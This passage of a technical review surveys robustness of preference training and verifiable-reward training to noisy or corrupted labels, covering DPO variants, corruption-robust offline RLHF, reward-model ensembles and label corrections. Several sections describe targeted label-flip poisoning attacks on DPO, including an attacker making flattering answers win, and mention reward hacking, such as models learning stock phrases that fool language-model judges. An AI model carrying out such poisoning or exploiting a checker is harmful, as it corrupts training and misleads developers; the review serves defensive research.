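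DPO-PRO does lead at α = 0.6, but a flip rate above one half reverses the preferences, so a true preference probability of 90% becomes 42%. All the training probabilities then lie between 40% and 60%, where a ρ of 0.1 makes indifference the best choice for every pair. In theory, the policy would stay at its starting point. The advantage may come from learning less from the reversed preferences.

In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without added noise to 63.9% at α = 0.3, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. DPO-PRO did best in the noisy case, but Kim and colleagues do not explain why its win rate nearly doubled with noise, so the comparison needs repeating.

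### How much noise ordinary training can take

In an October 2025 analysis, Im and Li study how well DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, rank new pairs after a limited number of training steps on noisy labels. They do not propose a new loss. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss, and SLiC uses a hinge loss.

The risk measured here is the share of new pairs for which the model's margin has the wrong sign. This is a more lenient standard than recovering the true preference probabilities. Random label flips at a rate below one half weaken the majority preference but do not reverse it, so a model can predict probabilities much too close to one half and still have a low risk.

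The theory describes each prompt by its embedding, the model's internal features at the last token. The embeddings form two clusters on a sphere, and the answer that is better in one cluster is worse in the other. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the risk is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the dimension of the embeddings and c a constant. This holds for every flip rate up to

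½ − O((2 + γ)/γ · √(log N / N)),

where N is the number of pairs. The flip rate does not appear in the bound itself, only in this condition. Below the threshold, flips do almost no harm, and more data moves the threshold closer to one half. For a given γ, the number of pairs required grows at least as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 20% to 40% flips takes about nine times as much data. For Llama's dimension of 4,096, the exponential is about 0.002 even at γ = 1/8. At d = 512, the dimension in the paper's simulations, it is 0.47 at the same γ and guarantees little.

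Im and Li consider two kinds of noise. In the mislabelled model, each label is flipped with probability ε. In the uncertain model, the better answer is preferred with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the difference in true reward and ω is the level of uncertainty. At ω = 1, a pair with a gap of 2 gets the wrong label 12% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 0.2 gets it 45% of the time. Errors are therefore more common when the two answers have similar rewards, as expected of careful raters. The guarantee is nearly the same for both kinds of noise.

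In simulations with two artificial clusters, accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates when the clusters were more concentrated or the dataset was larger, and it fell to 50% when half of the labels were flipped. Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours, "desire to remove safety precautions" and "willingness to make acausal trades". They avoided HH because it contains too much noise for a clean baseline. The distance between the average embeddings of the two sides was 5.1 for the safety statements and 18.3 for the trade statements, and accuracy on the trade statements withstood more noise. For both behaviours, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the two sides most widely and was the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was the least robust.

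Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a method such as Dr. DPO if the separation is small. They did not test whether that would help, since their experiments include no noise-robust loss. The theory also covers only the early phase of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, so it does not cover the later memorisation of wrong labels. Sorting short statements into two classes is also much simpler than comparing long answers.

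Real disagreement differs from both kinds of noise. Kim and colleagues list several causes: errors by language-model judges, differences in taste, inconsistency, and changes in a person's judgement over time. Some of these causes affect many labels in the same way. For example, if raters tend to choose the longer or more confident answer, their errors will concentrate on prompts where that answer is worse.

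Suppose that one third of the prompts are of this kind, with 60% of their labels wrong, and that all other labels are correct. The overall flip rate is 20%, but most labels in that third are wrong, and collecting more from the same raters would not change that. For these prompts, DPO would learn a 40% probability that the better answer is preferred. With ε = 0.2, rDPO would lower that probability to (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 33%, making the error worse. ROPO and Dr. DPO would do no better, because the correct labels for these prompts are in the minority and have higher losses.

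## Deliberately corrupted preferences and cautious reward estimates

rDPO and the other corrections for noisy labels assume that errors fall at random, or at least that most labels of every kind are right. An attacker who wants to steer a language model would choose which labels to falsify. This is still data corruption, not deployment shift, but it calls for worst-case guarantees like those of Zhang and colleagues for offline RL. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues carried such guarantees over to preference data in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, published in February 2024.

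### A policy for the least favourable reward

The dataset consists of N pairs of trajectories, each labeled with the preferred trajectory. As in the ε-contamination model, an adversary may alter both the trajectories and the labels in εN of the pairs. The environment is linear in d known features, episodes last H steps, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to each trajectory's total reward. The data contain no rewards, so the learner has to infer them from the comparisons.

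Mandal and colleagues choose the reward parameters θ that make the labels as probable as possible, but they count only the share 1 − ε of the pairs that θ explains best, whereas an ordinary fit would count them all. Their algorithm alternates between selecting these pairs and refitting θ to them, so with 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.05, each round leaves out the 50 worst-fitting pairs. Because the adversary may also have altered trajectories, the algorithm removes pairs with extreme features, which could dominate the fit, before the first round.

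If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the fitted θ is close to the truth. The algorithm then passes it to a corruption-robust offline RL method, such as robust LSVI, in place of the missing rewards. With poorer coverage, θ may be far off where the data are thin. The algorithm therefore builds a confidence set of all reward parameters whose average log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of the fit, where

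ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N) · ln(HN/δ)

and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Only the second term shrinks as the dataset grows.

The learner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value over the rewards in the set. Suppose the fitted values are 5.5 for route A and 7 for route B, but the set allows 5 to 6 for A and 2 to 9 for B. The learner chooses A because its lowest possible value is 5, while B's is 2. These values are relative to a fixed reference policy, since adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward would not change any label.

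With these constants, the method tolerates little corruption. If H = 10, d = 10 and ε = 1%, ζ is at least 1.9. A reward of zero for everything predicts each label with a probability of 50%, so its average log-likelihood is −0.69. That is at most 0.69 below the fit, which is less than ζ, so the zero reward belongs to the set. All policies are equally good under it, which makes it the least favourable reward, because under any reward the best policy does at least as well as the reference. The method then has no basis for choosing a policy. It reaches this point once ε exceeds about 0.116/(H√d), or 0.37% in the example.

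### What weaker coverage costs

Preference data need two kinds of coverage. The recorded steps have to show where actions lead, and the two trajectories in a pair have to differ in the features that affect the reward. If the robot falls equally often in both trajectories of every pair, the labels provide no information about how much a fall should lower the reward, however many falls the data contain.

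The table shows how the guaranteed gap between the learned policy and a good one depends on ε. The last two columns give only the factor that contains ε.

| Coverage | Order of the gap | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feature directions | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ · ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Target policy, low relative condition number | H^(5/4) · d^(3/4) · ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Target policy, bounded generalised coverage ratio | H² · d^(3/2) · √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

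Here ξ measures the coverage of the worst-covered direction, and ε^(1−o(1)) stands for ε · exp(√ln(1/ε)). This factor is nearly linear in ε only when ε is very small, and at ε = 1% it is hardly better than √ε.

The guarantee for full coverage also contains a factor of exp(2L), which the paper leaves out when it summarises its results. L is an upper limit on the size of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H, so exp(2L) can reach about 485 million for episodes of 100 steps. The factor arises because when one trajectory is far better than the other, raters almost always choose it, so their labels contain little information about how much better it is.

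The rate of ε^(1/4) comes from the search for the least favourable reward. To update θ, the algorithm needs the slope of the best policy's value with respect to θ, but robust LSVI returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. The algorithm therefore changes θ slightly in random directions and compares the resulting values. If each value may be wrong by 0.01, a step of 0.01 can give a slope that is wrong by 2. A step of 0.1 reduces this error to 0.2 but averages the function over a wider range of θ. The best step size leaves an error of the order of the square root of the error in the values. The error in the values is already of the order of √ε, so the final error is of the order of ε^(1/4). The number of calls to robust LSVI grows as d⁵/ε³, which is 10¹¹ for d = 10 and ε = 1%, ignoring other factors.

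Mandal and colleagues restore the √ε rate with a new offline RL method that also returns the average features of its policy. In a linear environment, these averages are the slope of the policy's value with respect to the reward parameters. If a policy reaches the goal 0.8 times per episode on average, raising the reward for the goal by 1 raises the policy's value by 0.8. However, the method needs a different coverage condition, and neither condition implies the other. Robust LSVI achieves √ε under the low relative condition number when the data include rewards. It is therefore unclear whether learning from comparisons is inherently harder or whether the difficulty comes only from this way of searching.

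Every version takes ε as an input. The paper reports preliminary simulations in a grid world and leaves language models to future work.

### Several agents with separate preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (March 2026) extends the problem to n agents that share an environment. Each pair of trajectories now has n labels, one for each agent's preference. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The Nash gap measures failure by adding up what each agent could gain from such a change.

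With full coverage, the guaranteed gap is on the order of n · ε^(1−o(1)), plus a term that vanishes with more data. The weaker condition requires the data to cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, because the learner can't tell whether a deviation would benefit the agent without records of it. Under this condition, the guaranteed gap is on the order of n√ε.

The single-agent method for obtaining √ε relies on a linear programme with no known counterpart for games, so the algorithm instead uses the fact that the true equilibrium must have nearly the smallest gap under any reward in the confidence set. The difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data then gives an approximate search direction.

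Both algorithms are impractical because they must compare all joint policies. A third algorithm is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents follow recommendations from a common random source and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore them. This weaker goal keeps the √ε rate and reduces the running time to quasi-polynomial, which is longer than polynomial but far shorter than exponential.

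### How many labels an attacker has to flip

For DPO, the attacker's task has a simple lower limit. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, as in rDPO's guarantee. They prove that the number of flips needed to make DPO learn a chosen target policy is at least

G / (2β),

where G is the size of the gradient of the clean loss at the target. This gradient measures how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from the target, so a policy that the clean data strongly contradict takes more flips. The gradient is a sum over all pairs. Doubling a dataset without changing its composition therefore roughly doubles the minimum, so the share of labels matters more than their number.

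This many flips may not be enough, because if an attacker can only reverse existing labels, there may be no set of flips that reaches the target. Determining whether such a set exists is computationally hard in general.

The effect of flipping a fixed number of preference labels depends heavily on which ones are flipped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 pairs and measured the KL divergence between the policy DPO learned and the one it learns from clean labels. The divergence was 0.041 when the flips were random and 0.289 when an attacker chose them to pull training towards a particular policy.

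### Trimming pairs before training

In the defence paper's threat model, the attacker may flip up to K of N labels but can't change the text or add pairs. The defender sees only the attacked data and knows an upper limit on K.

The defence scores each pair of answers by how much flipping its label would change the gradient, without trying to find the flipped labels. In DPO, the gradients for a correct and a flipped label point in opposite directions, and their weights, σ(−m) and σ(m), always add up to 1. In a log-linear model, a flip therefore changes the gradient by the same amount throughout training, which is β times the distance between the two answers' features. A flip can do little harm if the answers have nearly the same features. The defender can compute this impact score in advance, and flipping labels doesn't change it.

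Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps those K pairs but reduces their weights. With the paper's settings of K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the pair with the highest score gets a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 gets 0.30, and pairs near the cutoff keep almost their full weight.

The guarantee limits how far the gradient can be from that of DPO on clean data. For Trim-K, the error is at most

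(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K),

where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the highest score among the remaining pairs. The first term is the cost of discarding clean data, and the second is the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. Suppose two of ten pairs have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the others have 0.5, and K is 2. Trimming limits the effect of surviving flips to 0.125, but the cost of discarding data may be as high as 0.48, for a total of 0.605.

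In ordinary DPO, which has no defence against flips, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, or 0.38 in the example. The bound for Trim-K is always larger because S/N is one of its terms. A tighter version uses the actual effect of discarding data, but computing this requires the clean labels. The guarantee therefore does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang, Xu and Lai caution that it does not rank methods.

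### Results against three kinds of flips

The 160,000 pairs came from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection built from Reddit. A text encoder turned each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and training adjusted only 384 weights, so the main experiments did not train a language model to write text. The table shows the divergence from clean DPO, measured on sets of 100 candidate answers. "Highest impact" means the attacker flipped the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores. "Penalty" is an extra term that keeps the weights near their starting point.

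| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO + penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K + penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K + penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
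| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. At the flip rate of 30%, which the experimenters gave it, its correction makes each flip change the gradient 2.5 times as much as in DPO. Random flips cancel each other out despite this, but chosen ones add up. Dr. DPO failed because the correct labels had the higher losses once the model had begun to fit the false ones.

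Trim-K did best when the attacker used the same score as the defender, because it then removed exactly the flipped pairs. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, so the share of wrong labels fell only from 30% to about 25%, and it also removed about 28,000 correct pairs with high scores.

Adding the penalty reduced the divergence under the targeted attack from 0.335 to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced DPO's divergence to 0.130. About 93% of the improvement over undefended DPO came from staying near the starting point. Trimming still helped a little, since removing the same number of pairs at random gave a divergence 0.009 higher.

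WDPO and KLDPO, which are designed for a change in the population of raters, had the lowest divergence from clean DPO under the targeted attack. But their divergence was almost as high when every label was correct. WDPO's penalty also pulls the weights towards their starting values, and a model whose weights barely change will be stable whatever the labels are. Divergence doesn't measure answer quality, so the table can't show whether this stability is useful.

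Yang, Xu and Lai describe flipping 30% of the labels as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. On this and two other datasets, trimming with the penalty beat DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could reduce performance more than the attack did. The attack targeted ordinary DPO, and an attacker who knew about the trimming could choose lower-scoring pairs.

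### Ensembles of reward models

Many training pipelines fit a separate reward model to the preferences, then train the language model to maximise its score. The confidence set has no practical equivalent for a large neural network, but developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score, which penalises answers that the models score differently. Other versions subtract a multiple of the scores' spread from their average, or use a low quantile, as RIQL does with its Q-functions.

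Thomas Coste and colleagues tested cautious reward estimates in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). A large reward model served as the true reward, and smaller ones learned from its preferences, with 25% of the labels flipped in some experiments. With enough answers to choose from, picking the one that a single small model scores highest favours answers whose scores are too high. Cautious ensemble scores almost eliminated this problem and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

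Those flips were random, so different reward models can memorise different errors, and their scores then disagree. But when the models all learn the same error from the same data, their scores agree, as with RIQL's Q-functions. If an attacker has flipped the labels so that flattering answers win, every model will learn to reward flattery. A flattering answer with a true reward of 1 may then get scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, so taking the minimum is hardly more cautious than taking the average.

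The confidence set of Mandal and colleagues allows for corrupted preferences with the term 6εH√d, which does not depend on the amount of data. An ensemble has no such term, and more data from the same source makes its members agree more closely, even on a false reward. Training each member on a different random sample does not help, because the samples contain similar shares of wrong labels. If 30% of all labels are wrong, a sample of 10,000 pairs will nearly always have between 29% and 31% wrong.

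In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models in an ensemble can share errors even without an attacker. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, where a language model earns high scores without giving better answers, because all the members made similar mistakes.

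Training each ensemble member on ratings from a separate group would make the members' errors more independent. If an attacker controls one of five groups, the other four models can still give flattery a low score. But taking the minimum score lets the attacker block any good answer by making the corrupted model score it very low. Using the second-lowest score or the median prevents this, as long as the attacker controls only one group.

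## Wrong rewards in training language models to reason

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. Rewards can still be wrong if the reference answer is wrong or the checking program misjudges an answer. Both errors are forms of data corruption rather than deployment shift.

### Group relative policy optimisation

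Most RLVR experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO, not to be confused with the group-robust preference method). The model samples a group of answers to one problem, and answer i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

The group average replaces V(s), so GRPO needs no value network. Suppose the true result is 12 and four answers end in 12, 12, 15 and 7. The table gives their advantages under the correct reference answer and under two wrong ones.

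| Result | Reference 12 | Reference 15 | Reference 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 15 | −1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If r is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, training maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

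where clip keeps r within the stated range. At ε = 0.2, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. This limits the size of each step, but a wrong reference answer can push in the same direction at every step.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare rewards more influence. In a group of 16 answers, a successful answer has an advantage of 1 if half the group succeeds and 3.87 if it is the only success. An answer rewarded by mistake is therefore reinforced especially strongly when the other 15 fail. By contrast, RIQL's Huber loss limits the influence of outliers.

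Unlike ILQL, which learns from logged text, GRPO learns from answers that the model generates during training, but the reference answers are still a fixed dataset. GRPO has no Bellman targets, so a wrong reward on one problem affects other problems only through the shared network.

The harm a wrong reference does depends on what the model writes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. In the example, 15 is active and rewards a mistake, while 40 is inactive and only wastes the problem. The paper's formal definition of an inactive label requires a probability of exactly zero, which a language model almost never assigns. In practice, a wrong label is active when it appears among the sampled answers, and that can change during training.

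### Wrong labels that seemed harmless

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that bad rewards worked almost as well as good ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extensive pretraining in mathematics, and tested it on the MATH-500 problem set. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points and true rewards by 29.1, though the effect carried over poorly to other models. When the reference answers were all supposed to be wrong, accuracy came within 5% of that from clean training.

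Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reply that many of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had rejected. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and sometimes the checker failed to recognise the listed answer in a different form.

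They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to remove labels that matched any of those answers. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. That share is well below the eight in 20 found in the first inspection, which was probably an unlucky sample. A final manual check of 100 labels found no errors by the judge.

When trained only on labels verified to be wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC (the last two are American mathematics competitions) than when trained on clean labels. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any final answer in a box. When the labels were replaced with random whole numbers, accuracy was lower still, 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model.

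The correct labels in the original dataset probably explain only part of the change from 5% to 9%. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the loss grew from 1.5% with 10% wrong labels to 9.8% with all labels wrong. If it grows linearly between those points, the loss with 84% wrong labels should be about 8.3%. Differences in training or evaluation may account for the rest.

Training on the verified errors slightly improved the model's single best answer, but with several attempts per problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean labels, because the wrong labels were its own earlier answers, which it could easily reproduce. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training strengthens mistakes the model already tends to make.

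Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases with reference SQL queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment because the errors were already in the dataset and the result held for every model.

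### Why random rewards can help

A reward decided by coin toss does not depend on the answer, so on average it makes no answer more or less likely. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gains seen with random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes them to clipping, which under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve benchmark answers it memorised in pretraining.

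Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. The model's accuracy on unseen problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction, which seems to elicit useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

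An improvement over the untrained model is poor evidence that the model learned anything from noisy labels during RLVR. Comparisons with training with clean labels and with format-only rewards are more informative, and Zhu and Kang made both.

### Tolerance that depends on the model

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. They usually trained on 2,048 problems, each of which the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. With up to 30% of the reference answers wrong, most models stayed close to their results with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models did worse in those subjects at 50% and above, as did Qwen models on problems about graphs.

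The less tolerant models also reached their highest training reward sooner. In a separate test with eight clean problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps to reach it and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same whatever the share of wrong labels, so it was apparently learning individual answers. Its reasoning also supported its correct answers less often than Qwen's did.

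Rahman and colleagues tested whether preparation could help by training a Llama-3.2-3B base model on 52 billion further tokens of mathematical text and then on examples of worked reasoning. After both stages, the model learned well even with 70% wrong labels. They describe the worked reasoning as necessary, but under noisy rewards the mathematical text mattered more. The text still brought modest gains when combined with examples that gave only final solutions, while worked reasoning without the text brought no meaningful improvement.

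### How far the kind of noise explains the disagreement

Random errors in individual rewards do much less harm than wrong reference answers. If each reward has a 40% chance of being flipped, correct answers earn 0.6 on average and incorrect ones 0.4, so correct answers still earn more over many samples. If 40% of the reference answers are wrong instead, every correct answer to those problems earns 0, however often the model tries. According to Zhu and Kang, Ang Lv and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR worked with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random. This is compatible with Zhu and Kang's own result, but they object that real checking programs do not make random errors of this kind.

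Random whole numbers may have been so destructive as labels because the model occasionally matches them by accident. When one of its 16 answers to a problem matches, that answer gets an advantage of 3.87. If all labels are random, these matches provide nearly all of the training signal.

Zhu and Kang used wrong answers from the model itself, as did Rahman and colleagues, so the kind of noise does not explain why their results differ. The share of clean data matters more. At 70% noise, 614 of the 2,048 problems still have correct labels, while none do when every label is wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen could make most of its progress in mathematics from only eight correctly labeled problems. Some of their wrong labels may also have been correct answers that the checker rejected. If 16.4% of them were, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, the true noise rate was about 59%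 instead of 70%.

The two papers also interpret small losses differently. Zhu and Kang take a loss of 1.5% at 10% noise as a sign that no level of noise is safe, while Rahman and colleagues call similar results close to clean. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about two points, so one run can't show whether such a small loss is real.

### Correcting for a checker's error rates

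*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors by the checker. It cites a finding that over 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language models used as judges make the opposite mistake, and some accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

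Let ρ0 be the chance that a wrong answer passes the check and ρ1 the chance that a correct one fails. If R\* is the true reward, the observed reward R̃ averages

(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) · R\* + ρ0.

The backward correction (PGBC) solves this for the true reward and uses

R̂ = (R̃ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so before rounding its average is

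0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.

A wrong answer passes 10% of the time and averages

0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

Both averages equal the true reward. As with rDPO, the corrected values become extreme when errors are frequent. At ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.4, they are 3 and −2.

### Why group standardisation cancels the correction

Suppose one of four answers passes the check. The corrected rewards are 1.286 and three times −0.143, with an average of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619. The successful answer has an advantage of

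(1.286 − 0.214) / 0.619 = 1.73,

exactly as without the correction. Subtracting the group average removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. In ordinary GRPO, the backward correction therefore does nothing.

Cai and colleagues point this out in an appendix. Their implementation subtracts the average of the other answers in the group, then divides by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. But ρ0 still cancels in the subtraction. The gap between a passing and a failing answer is 1 before the correction and 1.43 after it, whatever mix of answers the group contains. The correction therefore only multiplies the gap by a constant, which acts like a higher learning rate and gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for leaving the reference model.

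The formula for the average observed reward also shows that there was little to correct. The added constant ρ0 has no effect on the policy on average, because it rewards all answers equally. The observed rewards therefore change the policy in the same average direction as the true rewards, with 70% of the strength. If error rates are constant, as the paper assumes, noise makes learning slower and more erratic but does not lead it towards wrong answers.

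### The forward correction

The forward correction (PGFC) needs only ρ1. In place of an advantage, a passing answer gets the weight ρ1 and a failing one ρ1 − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The averages are

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer, and

0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one.

On average, the method lowers the probability of wrong answers and does not directly change that of correct ones. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, the correct answers gain what the wrong ones lose. The average update is again 0.7 times the one that true rewards would give.

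The weights equal the observed reward minus 0.8, so subtracting a group average would cancel this correction too. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the weights directly. Replacing 0.8 with any other fixed number would give the same average direction, which fits their finding that scores hardly changed when they assumed values of ρ1 between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. The number does matter in individual groups. If all answers in a group fail, the model learns nothing under GRPO, while the forward correction makes every answer less likely, which may encourage the model to try something else.

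### Results with real checkers

To estimate ρ1 during training, Cai and colleagues use TinyV, a small language model, to re-check a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and TinyV accepts 5 of the 30 rejected answers it re-checks. That suggests the checker wrongly rejected about 10 of the 60, so ρ1 is about 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. The estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

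The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker + TinyV | Checker + TinyV + PGFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

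PGFC improved on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But without PGFC, restoring rewards to answers that TinyV accepted lowered the score for three of the four models. If wrongly rejected answers were the main problem, restoring those rewards should have helped. The gain from PGFC may therefore come from its different treatment of groups, not from its estimate of the checker's errors.

The corrections helped much more in a test where correct answers failed 5% or 45% of the time, depending on their format, and wrong answers passed 20% of the time. Ordinary GRPO ended at 17.6, below the untrained model's 20.3, while PGBC reached 31.2 and PGFC 31.9. Standardisation is again one possible reason. On a problem the model can't solve, a group of eight answers has an 83% chance of containing at least one false success, and if there is exactly one, it gets an advantage of 2.65.

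If a judge reliably accepts a stock phrase, however, the model can learn to use it, which raises ρ0. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that constant rates can't remove this bias and also recommend improving the checker. The same concern applies to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), which treats a vision model's verdicts on completed computer tasks as rewards with random errors.

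Wrong reference answers violate the assumption even more clearly, because every correct answer to a mislabelled problem is marked wrong. With 50% of labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tested PGFC, which they gave the true noise rates, and four other variants of GRPO that change its clipping, sampling or normalisation. None improved on GRPO by more than 2% across all benchmarks, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with clean labels. Training with PGFC on the uncorrected BIRD data gave scores 5.1% to 16.3% lower than training on the corrected examples.

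### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

Online label refinement (OLR), the method of Yang, Zhu and colleagues, tries to repair the reference answers during training. They observed that accuracy on mislabelled problems at first rises almost as fast as on clean ones, because skills learned from the clean problems carry over. For each problem, OLR records the most common answer in every epoch (one pass through the data) and the share of attempts that gave it. After an initial phase of about five epochs, it uses this answer as the label if two conditions hold:

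- The share has been rising, with a fitted slope above a threshold of about 0.05 per epoch.
- The answer is also the one that has been most common in the largest number of epochs.

Suppose the same answer had shares of 0.25, 0.375, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625 in five epochs. The slope of the fitted line is 0.0875, so OLR adopts the answer. An answer with a constant share of 0.9 has a slope of 0, so OLR keeps the original label even if that label is wrong.

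The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write. The active labels were wrong answers taken from its current attempts, so they always rewarded a mistake. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training.

| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, OLR |
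|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR raised scores in all ten settings, by an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. Its score with active labels was higher at 50% noise than at 30%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. With 4,000 problems and 50% noise, OLR raised the score by 5.6 points with inactive labels and 3.6 with active ones.

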